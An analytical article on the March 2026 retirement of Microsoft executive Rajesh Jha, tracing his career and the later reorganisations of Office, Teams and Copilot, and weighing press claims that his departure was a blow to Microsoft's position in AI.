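# The retirement of Rajesh Jha, head of Microsoft Office, and what it meant for Microsoft's position in AI

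## Rajesh Jha and the business he ran

On 12 March 2026 Microsoft told its employees that Rajesh Jha would retire on 1 July after more than 35 years at the company and stay on as an adviser. Jha ran Office, Windows and the company's AI assistant for workplaces. In *Microsoft announces Experiences + Devices leadership changes* (2026), he and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained that four of Jha's senior managers would report directly to Nadella.

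Some press reports called Jha's departure a blow to Microsoft's position in AI. That depends partly on how much of Microsoft's AI business he ran, and accounts of his job in the spring of 2026 differed slightly on this. His group, Experiences + Devices, made Office, the meeting and chat program Teams, Windows and the Surface computers. Microsoft (2025), introducing a podcast interview with him, put the group's size at "tens of thousands" of people.

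### From Microsoft Works to Office 365

Jha earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 1988 and a master's at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, in 1990. He joined Microsoft as a software engineer the same year. According to IIT Madras' *Shri. Rajesh Jha*, the citation for an alumni award, he worked on several releases of Microsoft Works, a simpler and cheaper alternative to Office, and then on multimedia software for consumers. He next spent several years on early versions of cloud services, which run on Microsoft's computers and reach customers over the internet. Later he ran Exchange (the server software that handles a company's email), Outlook (the program for reading it), SharePoint (for storing and sharing documents inside a company) and the planning tool Project.

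According to the university's award citation, Jha also oversaw planning, building and expanding the business services that grew into Office 365, the subscription version of Office. Award citations tend to flatter, but GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, also listed the launch of Office 365 among his responsibilities.

Companies had long bought Office one version at a time. They installed it on their own machines, ran their own email servers, and paid for the next version only if they chose to upgrade. Large customers often paid for maintenance as well. With a subscription, a company pays for each user for as long as that person uses the software, while Microsoft runs the servers and releases new features as they become ready.

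A hypothetical example shows why the change was both attractive and frightening. Suppose a firm with 100 employees pays $300 per employee for a version of Office and keeps it for six years. Microsoft receives $30,000 in the first year and nothing after that. If the firm instead pays $100 per employee per year, Microsoft receives $10,000 in the first year, reaches a total of $30,000 by the end of the third and has $60,000 by the end of the sixth. But Microsoft is worse off for the first two years, and it also has to pay for the servers.

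In the podcast interview, Jha recalled being wary of such a basic change to the business, and said the commitment of Steve Ballmer, Nadella's predecessor as chief executive, helped him get past his doubts. So the resolve to move to the cloud came at least partly from above him, and his own contribution was more in carrying out the move.

The shift to subscriptions had plainly worked by July 2017, when Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that the workplace version of Office 365 now brought in more revenue than traditional Office. *Microsoft Office 365 Just Hit a Big Milestone* (Vanian, 2017) reported that this was a first. Quarterly sales of Office 365 to businesses were 43% higher than a year earlier, according to eWEEK's *Microsoft Q4 FY17 Earnings Lifted by Increased Business Demand for Its Cloud*. Microsoft's *FY17 Q4* results show that revenue from all business versions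 of Office together rose by only 6%, or $1.2 billion, over the fiscal year, because falling sales of traditional licences offset part of the growth in subscribers. (Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June, so Jha's leaving date, 1 July 2026, was the first day of fiscal year 2027, or FY27.) The two percentages cover different periods, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that much of the subscription revenue came from customers who were already paying for Office in another way. The main benefit to Microsoft was more regular income. Chris Voce, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told eWEEK that the company was converting licence buyers into "a more dependable cloud revenue stream".

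Once a company pays for Office by the user and gets it from Microsoft's servers, Microsoft can also add other paid products to the same account without asking anyone to install a new version. This benefit mattered more after 2022, and Microsoft sold its AI assistant to companies this way.

### Experiences + Devices

Microsoft's senior ranks, in ascending order, are corporate vice president, president, executive vice president (EVP) and chief executive. Jha was a corporate vice president until September 2016, when Qi Lu, the head of the group that contained Office, Skype and the search engine Bing, left to recover from an injury. In an email to staff, reproduced in Windows Central's *Internal email from Satya Nadella offers more info on Microsoft leadership changes*, Nadella put Jha in charge of the Office Product Group, added him to the senior leadership team and had him report directly to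 Nadella. Gadgets 360 (2016) reported that Jha was also promoted to EVP. Bing and the voice assistant Cortana, which Lu had also run, went to Harry Shum, who headed a new group for AI and research.

Jha's job grew again on 29 March 2018, when Terry Myerson, the head of Windows, left. Nadella divided up Myerson's responsibilities (Nadella, 2018, *Satya Nadella email to employees*). Jha got the hardware, the parts of Windows that people see and use, and the team that helped companies manage their Windows machines. Together with Office, these became Experiences + Devices. Nadella wanted Windows, Office and other companies' programs to feel like one product across a person's computers and phones. The engineers who built the underlying Windows platform went to Azure, which rents out computing power and storage. Azure was part of another new group, Cloud + AI, under Scott Guthrie. Shum kept AI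 research. Nadella had now expanded Jha's job twice, both times giving the core AI work to someone else.

Microsoft published no revenue figure for the resulting group. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Leadership Shakeup in Experiences + Devices Team*, the group straddled two of the company's reporting segments, one for Microsoft 365 and one for Windows. The Microsoft 365 segment also includes LinkedIn, which Jha never ran. Any revenue figure that a news story attaches to him is therefore an approximation.

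### Microsoft 365 Copilot and its suppliers

Microsoft 365, the subscription that grew out of Office 365, includes the Office programs, email, file storage and Teams. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that drafts, summarises and answers questions inside those programs. NewsX describes it as an add-on to the commercial subscriptions, and Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* feature *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*, gives the price as $30 per user per month.

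The employer buys one licence, called a paid seat, for each employee who is to have the assistant. A company with 1,000 employees on Microsoft 365 might buy Copilot for only 100 of them, at $3,000 a month. It would count as a Copilot customer even though 900 of its employees had no paid seat, so a press release that counts companies doesn't show how many employees have one.

Microsoft also sells AI agents, which carry out tasks of several steps. An agent might gather figures from a set of files, build a spreadsheet and email it to a colleague, while a plain assistant would only answer a question about the figures. In the podcast interview, Jha urged the leaders of established firms to start using agents at once. He thought the hard part was choosing which processes to hand over, and then being strict about security and measuring the return.

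Each of these products relies on an AI model, a system that takes in text and produces an answer. A company that provides the model for another company's product is a model supplier. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, was Microsoft's first major supplier, and Microsoft has invested in it since 2019. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models and sells agents that compete with Microsoft's own. NewsX notes that Microsoft put models from both companies into Copilot under Jha. Kahn explains that when Microsoft uses an outside model, it must pay the supplier according to how much text the model processes.

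Microsoft still had to build the products around the AI models. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, described their usual design to investors in Microsoft's *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024), the transcript of a conference session. A large, advanced model handles most of the interesting work, smaller models handle simple requests more cheaply or quickly, and another layer of software routes each request to a model. Jha's engineers had to fit the assistant into Word, Outlook and Teams, which customers expected to keep working while the AI parts changed every few months. Jha recounted on the podcast that he told his staff to run "a hundred miles an hour" and to keep the chaos away from customers.

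### What was his in early 2026, and what was not

The table shows who ran each business just before the announcement of 12 March 2026. It draws on the lists of managers that GeekWire and CRN (*Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives*) published at the time, Kahn's account of the company, and Nadella's earlier memos.

| Business | Executive responsible | Part of Jha's group? |
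|---|---|---|
| Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ryan Roslansky | Yes |
| Dynamics 365 and some Copilot tools for businesses | Charles Lamanna | Yes |
| Teams and SharePoint | Jeff Teper | Yes |
| Core infrastructure of Microsoft 365 | Perry Clarke | Yes |
| Windows and Surface | Pavan Davuluri | Yes |
| Consumer Copilot, Bing, the Edge browser, Microsoft's own AI models | Mustafa Suleyman | No |
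| Azure | Scott Guthrie | No |
| AI strategy and partnerships | Kevin Scott | No |
| Sales and other commercial operations | Judson Althoff | No |
| LinkedIn | Roslansky, answering to Nadella | No |

The first two rows date from June 2025. Roslansky, then chief executive of LinkedIn, took on Office as a second job and answered to Jha for it, and Lamanna moved from Guthrie's group to Jha's, as GeekWire reported. Lamanna brought with him Dynamics 365, a line of software for sales and business planning, and some Copilot tools for corporate technologists, according to *Microsoft’s LinkedIn chief to run office group in AI shakeup* (Day, 2025). Redmond Channel Partner (2025), a trade publication, saw the change as an attempt to bring Microsoft's productivity software and LinkedIn closer together.

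The change put Jha in charge of nearly all of Microsoft's workplace software, including business applications he had never run, but it also placed another executive vice president, Roslansky, between him and the Office programs. Roslansky reported directly to Jha, although they held the same rank. From June 2025, Roslansky had immediate charge of Microsoft 365 Copilot. He kept Office after Jha announced his retirement and is now leaving too, as Millward reported in *Microsoft's Ryan Roslansky To Exit, Copilot Maker Shifts Leadership* (2026).

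Consumer Copilot is the most likely source of confusion, since Microsoft gave two different assistants the same name. It is a chatbot for the general public that competes with ChatGPT. Until March 2024, Mikhail Parakhin ran it together with Bing and Edge, inside Experiences + Devices. Then Microsoft hired Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and of the startup Inflection, to lead a new division, Microsoft AI. In the memo announcing this, Nadella moved Parakhin's whole team, with all three products, to Suleyman. Jha was to continue building "Copilot for Microsoft 365" in close partnership with the new division. Windows and Surface stayed with Davuluri, according to Thurrott's *Mikhail Parakhin Steps Aside in the Wake of Microsoft AI Reorg*. The two assistants were run separately until 17 March 2026, five days after Jha's announcement, when Microsoft brought them together with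 *Announcing Copilot leadership update*.

GeekWire's March 2026 report on the retirement listed "Search" among the things Jha's group encompassed. If that meant Bing, it was true before the 2024 split but not afterwards. Microsoft's *Rajesh Jha*, a biography for its Ignite conference in November 2024, listed Microsoft 365, Windows, Surface, Teams, mixed reality and several smaller programs under him, but not Bing, Edge or search. GeekWire may have been working from an older description of the group. It might also have meant the tool within Microsoft 365 that searches a company's own files, though it would be odd to list that alongside Windows.

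Guthrie had run Azure as part of Cloud + AI since 2018, and CRN still listed him as head of that group in early 2026. Jha's products ran on Microsoft's cloud, but he never managed the business of renting it to other companies, including AI developers.

Scott appears to have been responsible for the OpenAI partnership, though the evidence is indirect. In the March 2024 memo, Nadella made him responsible for AI strategy across the company, including partnerships. Scott was still chief technology officer in early 2026, when Cisco's *Systems & AI* listed him as a speaker. His connection with OpenAI went back to the beginning. The Goldman Sachs host at the 2024 conference credited him with perhaps having brought Nadella and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, together. Scott replied, "Certainly, not entirely". The host's compliment is weaker evidence of his role than the memo.

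Nadella was also deeply involved. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Kahn writes, Nadella reassured investors, worked with Altman to put pressure on the board and offered to hire OpenAI's staff. Kahn's long history of Microsoft's AI effort, published in May 2026, does not mention Jha. That may mean little, since Jha was already on his way out and the article is mostly about who would fix Copilot next. Still, it fits the division of labour in Nadella's memos, in which Jha ran the workplace product and others managed the partnership that supplied its models.

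## What Microsoft announced and how it was reported

Jha and Nadella announced the change in two memos to employees, which Microsoft posted on its website on the morning of Thursday, 12 March 2026. The memos total roughly 400 words, and most of what reporters published that day came from them. Jha's memo covered the practical arrangements, while Nadella's was a tribute that praised Jha's "operational rigor" and placed him in the "pantheon" of leaders who had shaped the company.

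### The arrangements

Jha's leaving date of 1 July gave him 111 days to hand over the job. He did not say what he would advise on afterwards, or for how long. Two other senior executives got similar arrangements in the same year. Phil Spencer, the head of Xbox, announced his retirement in February and was to advise through the summer, Warren reported in *Microsoft’s head of experiences and devices is retiring, triggering a shakeup*, for the technology site The Verge. Roslansky became an adviser to Nadella when he announced his exit in October, Millward reported. So Jha's advisory role is weak evidence that Microsoft thought him hard to replace.

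Jha named seven executives. The table gives their titles before the announcement, as CRN listed them, and what changed.

| Executive | Title before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Perry Clarke | President, Microsoft 365 Core | EVP, reporting to Nadella |
| Charles Lamanna | President, Business & Industry Copilot | EVP, reporting to Nadella |
| Pavan Davuluri | President, Windows + Devices | EVP, reporting to Nadella |
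| Ryan Roslansky | EVP and chief executive of LinkedIn | Reporting to Nadella for Office as well as LinkedIn |
| Jeff Teper | President, Collaborative Apps and Platforms | EVP |
| Sumit Chauhan | Corporate vice president, Office products | President |
| Kirk Koenigsbauer | Corporate vice president and chief operating officer, Experiences + Devices | President |

CRN said in its headline that Nadella had promoted seven people, but one of them, Roslansky, was already an executive vice president, as CRN noted later in the article. Only his reporting line changed. Jha did not name a new manager for Teper, Chauhan or Koenigsbauer.

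He also put off most of the detail. Between March and June, he and his senior managers would work out the structure of the teams and what he called "decision ownership", meaning who has the final say on what, so that everything was ready for the start of FY27. He wrote that the intent was to "minimize changes and not lose the great momentum we have". Five days later Microsoft reorganised the leadership of Copilot. That contradicted Jha's promise if it covered Copilot as a whole, but he may have meant only the teams inside his own group.

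### How long had they planned it?

Jha wrote that he and Nadella had been working on succession "for some time". If true, Microsoft had a chance to prepare, which bears on whether his departure was a blow. But the phrase is close to standard at Microsoft. Terry Myerson used it about his own exit as head of Windows in 2018, in an email that Fortune (2018) quoted. Nadella (2023) used it in *A change to Microsoft marketing leadership*, about the succession to Chris Capossela, the head of marketing. A month before Jha's announcement, Nadella (2026) used it again in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, when Charlie Bell gave up running Microsoft's security business to work as an engineer. None of these messages gives the date the planning began.

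The arrangements are better evidence that Jha's retirement was planned. Microsoft had four successors ready when it announced the news, and he was to leave on the first day of a fiscal year. A company reacting to a sudden resignation could have assigned the new titles quickly, but it would probably not have had nearly four months' notice. The reorganisation of June 2025, which brought Roslansky and Lamanna into Jha's group, may also have been a step towards his retirement, though it had other plausible purposes.

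Jha's memo shows that Microsoft had settled who would report to Nadella but not yet who would make which decisions. The company does seem to have planned the change, but only for the top of the organisation.

### The three unchanged priorities

"Our priorities around SFI, QEI, and Copilot remain unchanged," Jha told his staff. He didn't spell out the abbreviations.

SFI is the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. According to CRN, Microsoft launched it in 2023 after a breach of Exchange Online, its hosted email service, compromised accounts at several US government agencies. In Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter*, Nadella wrote that the company had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its most urgent security work.

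QEI stands for Quality Excellence Initiative, the name Nadella used in both the shareholder letter and his February memo about Bell. CRN also got it right, but Warren expanded it as "Quality Engineering Initiative" inside what he presented as a quotation from Jha, and Neowin's *Senior Microsoft executive announces retirement as org chart shakes yet again* has the same wording. The program is meant to make Microsoft's services more reliable and covers matters such as how engineers introduce changes to a running service and how they respond to failures.

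Neither program was Jha's own. Bell oversaw QEI, according to CRN, working with Scott Guthrie of the cloud group and Mala Anand, the chief customer experience officer. Jha's list also follows the three priorities Nadella had set for the whole company in the shareholder letter (security, quality and AI innovation), except that it replaces AI innovation with Copilot. His departure gave Microsoft no reason to drop any of these priorities, so the promise to keep them was easy to make. Because the memo was written to reassure his teams, it can't be used to judge whether they would pursue the priorities as well without him.

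### What the memos left out

Neither man gave any reason for the departure beyond retirement, which is a sufficient explanation for someone aged 60, as GeekWire reported Jha to be. The accounts by GeekWire, CRN and Warren showed no sign of a quarrel, though companies sometimes present a forced exit as a retirement, and the memos might have read much the same in that case.

Nadella also named no single successor to Jha, as Engadget's *Another longtime Microsoft executive is retiring* and Warren's report both noted. When the previous head of Office left in 2016, Nadella gave Jha the whole group, but this time he let the top job lapse without explaining why.

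The memos don't mention OpenAI or Anthropic either. Neither memo contains the term "AI", and Nadella didn't mention Copilot. People don't usually discuss suppliers in a farewell message, so it would be a mistake to read much into the omission, even though Lamanna had helped to announce a product called Copilot Cowork only three days earlier. According to the trade-press article *Microsoft shuffles leadership as Copilot and AI agents reshape its core products* (2026), Microsoft based Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's own agent, Claude Cowork, whose release in January had stoked fears for the future of subscription software.

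Some reports went beyond what Jha and Nadella wrote. MediaPost's *Microsoft Reshuffles Ad Parent Division, Jha To Retire*, for example, said Microsoft aimed to speed up the spread of AI and Copilot across its products. MediaPost may have heard this from a spokesperson or inferred it from the new structure.

### Where the word "blow" came from

The description of Jha's retirement as a blow comes from a report by Jordan Novet of CNBC. The news site News.az reposted it, which makes the view look more widely shared than it was. Other journalists working from the same memos did not call the retirement a blow. Singh's (2026) Reuters report, *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha, head of experiences and devices unit, to retire*, gave the dates, products and promotions but no opinion on what the loss would mean. Engadget and Neowin treated the news as one of many departures that year.

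The reporter called Jha's retirement a blow because Microsoft was in the awkward position of being both a customer and a rival of OpenAI and Anthropic. That position, Jha's seniority and his departure are facts. Calling his departure a blow is the reporter's judgement, and it assumes that Jha was important to how Microsoft handled this position and that his successors would handle it less well.

The first half of that premise is partly true. Jha mattered on the competing side, through Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Nadella and Kevin Scott appear to have managed the buying. Nobody could have known on 12 March whether his departure was a blow, because that depends on whether Microsoft does worse without him than it would have done with him, and he was going to be in his job for another 111 days.

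News reports also use the word "blow" freely about executives who leave. In September 2023, when Panos Panay resigned as Microsoft's chief product officer, the headline on Davalos and Bass (2023), in *Microsoft’s product chief, who had led the tablet and mixed reality businesses*, called his departure "a blow to the company's hardware ambitions". Such a headline shows that a journalist who follows the company thinks the executive mattered, but it appears before anyone can measure the company's loss.

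### The opposite reading

A day later, Scott Bickley, an advisory fellow at Info-Tech Research Group, which advises corporate technology departments, gave the most direct challenge to the idea that the retirement was a blow to Microsoft. In the trade-press article that described Copilot Cowork, he called it a chance for the company to "reshape and refocus its leadership over internal products" while carrying out plans it had already made.

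Bickley thought Copilot, Windows, Office and the rest of Microsoft 365 had grown so large and complicated that it was "debatable" whether one person could run them all successfully. He argued that several experienced leaders, each with a narrower job, should be able to move faster. He also expected corporate customers to see the change as an internal matter rather than a new product strategy. If they did, they would have little reason to buy less.

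Jha's record somewhat weakens the first point, since he had run Office and Windows together since 2018. But he had overseen Lamanna's business applications for only nine months, and AI agents had made every part of the job harder. One executive may have been able to manage the group in 2018 but not in 2026. Still, Bickley offered no evidence that the group's size had slowed it down. His claim about speed was a forecast, made as early as the CNBC verdict and no easier to check at the time.

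The same article quotes the head of the research firm Amalgam Insights, who thought Roslansky's success with LinkedIn could carry over to Microsoft 365. That comment dates from Roslansky's appointment in 2025 and is about him, one of the successors, so it doesn't show that a second analyst welcomed Jha's exit.

Warren and GeekWire both treated the news as part of a wider change in Microsoft's leadership, and neither called it good or bad. Warren saw "another flattening" of upper management. Davuluri had taken decisions about Windows to Jha, who took them to Nadella if necessary. Now Davuluri could go straight to Nadella. GeekWire similarly described Nadella as building his leadership around a broader group of direct reports, with AI and Copilot among the top priorities. More direct reports mean more work for a chief executive, but Nadella had put Judson Althoff in charge of the commercial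 business in 2025, which Warren understood as a way to free Nadella for technical matters.

Flattening also makes disputes between teams harder to settle, a drawback Bickley does not address. Suppose the Windows team wants Copilot to open a customer's files from the desktop, the Office team wants people to open them in Word, and the engineers who run Microsoft 365's core systems worry about the extra load. Until July 2026, all three teams answered to Jha, who could settle the matter. After that, only Nadella had authority over all three, and he was also responsible for Azure, LinkedIn, Xbox and the rest of the company. The trade-press article itself included a warning that the four leaders might work toward different goals, because it was unclear which responsibilities each would get. Jha had promised his staff an answer by the end of June.

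## Who took over each part of the job

Microsoft reassigned Jha's responsibilities in stages, and part of the arrangement lasted only until October. The plan of 12 March fit Jha's stated wish to "minimize changes". The four successors (Roslansky, Lamanna, Davuluri and Clarke) each kept the products they already ran, and the main change was that they would lose the layer of management above them. Only Teams and SharePoint lacked a clear place, because Jha had not named a new manager for Jeff Teper, who ran both.

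Reporters disagreed about when the four would start answering to Nadella. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Windows and Devices lead now reports directly to CEO Satya Nadella* described the change as immediate, and GeekWire reported on 17 March that Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna already answered to him. Neowin expected the change in July, and Warren (2026), in *Microsoft’s Office and LinkedIn chief now runs Teams in latest reshuffle*, gave 30 June. June or July is more likely, because Jha was still writing to staff about the group's structure in May. If so, he still formally led the group during two of the three reorganisations that followed.

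### The two Copilots become one

The first change came on 17 March, five days after the announcement of Jha's retirement, when Nadella merged Microsoft 365 Copilot with consumer Copilot, which he had moved to Mustafa Suleyman's division in 2024. Jacob Andreou took charge of the "Copilot experience" for both companies and the general public, including its design and engineering. Andreou had joined Microsoft the year before, after eight years at Snap, the maker of Snapchat, and had been leading consumer Copilot, according to GeekWire. He became an executive vice president under Nadella, with a "dotted line" to Suleyman, which in most companies means regularly consulting a second manager who doesn't have the final say. Suleyman was to concentrate on building AI models.

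In the memos that Microsoft posted that day, Nadella described Copilot as a system with four parts: the experience, the platform, the Microsoft 365 apps and the AI models. Andreou was responsible for the experience and Suleyman for the models. Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna were to lead the apps and the platform, but Nadella did not specify how they would divide the work. The five executives formed a new Copilot Leadership Team and had "the next few weeks" to align their staff.

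Suppose an employee asks Copilot, inside Word, to draft a report from last month's sales files. Andreou's team would design the panel where the employee types the request, and Roslansky's would make Word itself. The platform built by engineers under Clarke and Lamanna would find the files, check that the employee may open them and pass the text to a model, which might come from Suleyman's division or an outside supplier. If the draft came back slow or wrong, the fault could lie with any of the five leaders' teams. A joint leadership team makes sense for such a product, but it meant that many people now had to agree.

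Roslansky lost the most. He kept the Office programs, but Andreou now led the assistant inside them, which was the most important AI product in Jha's group. This change came less than a week after an announcement that had seemed to leave the assistant's leadership unchanged. Neither Jha nor Davuluri had a seat on the leadership team, although Jha had 106 days left in his job.

Jha's retirement probably did not cause the merger. Suleyman told his staff he had been working with other leaders "for a while now" on a strategy to unify the two assistants, which suggests the plan predated the 12 March announcement. GeekWire explained the merger as a new attempt to gain ground as AI moved from chatbots to agents, and mentioned Jha's succession only to explain who reported to whom. The retirement may still have affected the timing, because merging two products usually means taking one away from somebody,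 which is easier when that executive is about to retire.

Nadella, who announced the retirement with Jha, must have known on 12 March that a large change to Copilot was close. This makes it more likely that "minimize changes" was a promise only about the teams inside Jha's own group.

### LinkedIn, Teams and the core services

Roslansky also stepped down as LinkedIn's chief executive in April. Reuters reported on 22 April that Daniel Shapero, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, had replaced him with immediate effect. LinkedIn had more than 1.3 billion members and had brought in 6.3% of Microsoft's revenue in 2025, so running it was a large job to combine with Office. Roslansky kept oversight of LinkedIn as an executive vice president, according to Quartz (2026), and Shapero reported to him.

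At the time this looked like preparation for a bigger role at Microsoft, and about two weeks later Roslansky got one. Warren, who had spoken to unnamed sources and seen an internal memo, reported in early May that Roslansky was taking over Teams and would lead it together with Office in a new Work Experiences Group.

Lamanna gained even more. His group, now called Copilot, Agents and Platform, took in SharePoint, the file-storage service OneDrive, a team called Data Platform and Growth, and the core services of Microsoft 365, the shared systems that its programs depend on. It also included BizChat, the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot where employees can ask about their company's documents and messages. That seems to conflict with Nadella's decision in March to give Andreou the whole Copilot experience, including engineering. Perhaps Lamanna's engineers built the chat's underlying systems and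 Andreou's built the interface, but Warren's account leaves the division unclear.

The reorganisation divided Teper's old job between two of the successors. Roslansky took over Teams, and Teper moved under Lamanna as executive vice president for apps and agents. Kirk Koenigsbauer, whom Jha had promoted to president in March, also moved under Lamanna, to run Data Platform and Growth.

Clarke lost the team that had been the reason for the promotion. After nearly a decade in charge of the core services, Clarke became chief technology officer of "Application Systems". In a memo that Warren quotes, Jha described the job as overseeing the architecture of Microsoft 365 and Copilot, and how efficiently it worked with AI models, the Azure cloud and chips. For example, Clarke might work out how to answer a routine Copilot request with less computing power, while engineers in Lamanna's group made the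 changes.

Clarke would still report to Nadella, so this was not an obvious demotion. Charlie Bell had made a similar move in February, from security chief to engineer. Efficiency is also a serious problem for a company that pays for every Copilot request. But Clarke no longer managed the thousands of decisions involved in running a live service, and the change came less than two months after Jha named the successors. Whether Clarke asked for it is unknown.

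Davuluri kept Windows and Surface and also took over the team from Intentional Software, which Microsoft acquired in 2017. Its founder, Charles Simonyi, had overseen the creation of Word and Excel when he first worked at Microsoft.

Windows Report's *LinkedIn’s Former CEO, Ryan Roslansky, Reportedly Now Heads Microsoft Teams* gave the same details but took them from Warren, so it isn't independent confirmation. Millward provided better confirmation in October, giving Lamanna the title Warren had reported and describing Roslansky as overseeing Office, Outlook and Teams.

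By May, Jha's promise no longer held, even on a narrow reading. Microsoft had moved Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the core services to different executives, all within his own group. Warren reported that Jha's retirement had triggered these changes. Jha took part in them, since he wrote the memo about Clarke's job, and he shares the responsibility if the new structure was worse than the old one. The changes did meet his other aim of settling the organisation before the fiscal year began on 1 July.

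### Roslansky leaves

Jha appears to have left as planned, since Millward's October report refers to his departure as a past event. Neither Jha nor Microsoft seems to have commented publicly on his work as an adviser. The structure he left behind lasted three months.

On 1 October Microsoft announced that Roslansky was leaving after nearly 18 years at LinkedIn and Microsoft. He would advise Nadella until the end of the year, but his teams got new managers at once. Sumit Chauhan, who ran the Office product group, and Lan Ye, a president whose work includes Teams, now reported to Lamanna, while Jon Friedman, the chief design officer of Microsoft 365, reported to Andreou. Shapero would report directly to Nadella, according to The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Ryan Roslansky Is Leaving After Nearly 18 Years At LinkedIn and Microsoft* (2026).

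Roslansky gave a family reason. In a message on Microsoft's website that Millward quotes, he wrote that leading the next phase of the work well would mean "being in Redmond full time, every day", and that his family's life was in the San Francisco Bay Area. His youngest daughter had just started high school. Redmond, where Microsoft has its headquarters, is about 700 miles from the Bay Area, so the explanation is believable.

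It is unclear why Roslansky could run Office from California in 2025 but not in late 2026. One possible reason is that the job had grown. In 2025 Office was his second job, and he reported to Jha. By July 2026 he also had Teams and reported directly to Nadella. If so, Jha's retirement helped cause Roslansky's exit by making Office a job that an executive could no longer do from another city. But this is a guess. Microsoft was also tying Office more closely to Copilot, which alone might have required someone in Redmond.

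The Verge mentioned another possible source of friction. About a month before he left, Roslansky had written a post describing documents written entirely by AI as "a doom loop" for workers, and warning of "a very expensive way to avoid writing and reading". He was criticising careless use of AI, which is compatible with wanting people to use it well, but the remark was still striking from the head of Office while Microsoft was selling an assistant that writes documents. The Verge didn't claim that the post was connected to his exit. Nadella praised his work on Copilot and wrote that he "leaves the organization in a strong position", though companies nearly always praise departing executives this way.

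Roslansky left more abruptly than Jha, handing over his teams on the day of the announcement, while Jha had almost four months to hand over his. But Roslansky left a week after Microsoft launched an overhauled Copilot, which it called an operating system for work, and an executive who wanted an orderly exit might well wait for a launch like that. Microsoft also had a successor ready, since Lamanna already ran the systems that Office and Teams depended on.

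### How much of the March plan survived

The table lists the most senior executive in charge of each product, other than Jha and Nadella. The May entries are based on Warren and the October entries on Millward.

| Product | Before 12 March 2026 | After the May changes | After 1 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook | Roslansky | Roslansky | Lamanna |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Roslansky | Andreou (experience), Lamanna (platform) | Andreou (experience), Lamanna (platform) |
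| Teams | Teper | Roslansky | Lamanna |
| SharePoint and OneDrive | Teper | Lamanna | Lamanna |
| Core services of Microsoft 365 | Clarke | Lamanna | Lamanna |
| Dynamics 365 | Lamanna | Lamanna | Lamanna |
| Windows and Surface | Davuluri | Davuluri | Davuluri |

Of the four successors, only Davuluri still had roughly the same job as in March. Lamanna had kept his March responsibilities, but they were now a small part of a much larger job. Clarke had moved to a job that didn't include the core services, and Roslansky was leaving. The October arrangement appears to have held into early December.

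Until June 2025 Lamanna was a corporate vice president in the cloud group, as Fortune (2025) reported, and did not work for Jha. Sixteen months later he ran most of what Jha had run. The exceptions were Windows and Surface, which Davuluri led, and the design and feel of Copilot, which Andreou led. Microsoft did not name one person to succeed Jha in March, but by October Lamanna had come close to filling that role.

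Scott Bickley argued that several leaders with narrower jobs would move faster than one person in charge of everything. Microsoft tried that arrangement in full for only three months, which is too short to test his argument. After October, one executive again ran most of the workplace software, this time someone with about 16 months' experience of it.

The concentration lets Lamanna settle disputes between the Office and core-services engineers, which would have gone to Nadella between July and October. Disagreements with the Windows team would still go to Nadella, as would disagreements about how Copilot should look inside Word, because Friedman and Andreou are outside Lamanna's group.

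There was less change at lower levels. Chauhan stayed on as one of the leaders of Office when Roslansky arrived in June 2025, and she still ran the Office product group in October 2026. (Jha had made her a president in March, but Millward gives her rank as executive vice president since May. She may have been promoted again, or this may be an error.) An engineer working on Word could well have had the same immediate managers all year, despite the changes at the top. Engineers on Teams had less continuity. Their most senior manager below Jha or Nadella was Teper until May, then Roslansky, then Lamanna.

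The handover therefore did little to "minimize changes" at the top of the organisation, but did better for the people who do most of the work. The reporting lines alone don't show whether Jha's departure disrupted Microsoft's products, because a reorganisation can take up months of meetings or remove an obstacle that had been slowing everyone down.

We also can't tell from this one case what would have happened if Jha had stayed. Microsoft reorganised his group while he was there too, moving consumer Copilot out of it in 2024 and bringing Roslansky and Lamanna into it in 2025. The three reorganisations between mid-March and the start of October came faster, but AI products were also changing faster. The merger of the two Copilots would probably have happened anyway. The May changes are much easier to attribute to the retirement, because Microsoft had to divide Jha's responsibilities among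 other people. Roslansky's exit did the most to undo the plan, and it may or may not have resulted from the retirement.

### Other departures and the exit offers

Jha was one of several senior people to leave Microsoft or change jobs in 2026. Phil Spencer, the head of Xbox, was the first to leave, in February, after 38 years. According to Pure Xbox's *Microsoft CEO Shares His Thoughts On The Major Leadership Changes At Xbox* (2026), he had told the company of his plans in 2025. Like Jha's, his departure was prepared long in advance, but Microsoft filled his job differently. Asha Sharma, previously president of the AI group CoreAI, took over all of Xbox, even though its president, Sarah Bond, was also leaving. So Microsoft had no general policy of breaking up retiring executives' jobs, but chose to break up Jha's.

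Two more departures came from outside the product groups. Frank Shaw, the head of communications, was to leave at the end of the year (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft comms chief Frank Shaw to exit after nearly three decades*). He had worked with all three of Microsoft's chief executives (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft head of communications Frank Shaw leaving after nearly 30 years*). Less than two weeks after that news, Microsoft moved communications out of marketing and put it under Brad Smith, the company's president and vice chair (Bishop, 2026, *Internal memos*). Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science and a former head of Microsoft Research, announced his exit in the same week as Roslansky (Stiffler, 2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*).

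Bell only partly belongs on this list, because he stayed at Microsoft. Including him, the list has seven people in eight months: Spencer, Bond, Bell, Jha, Shaw, Lee and Roslansky. Microsoft employs about 223,000 people, and some of its many senior executives leave every year, so it is impossible to tell whether 2026 was unusual without a count for earlier years.

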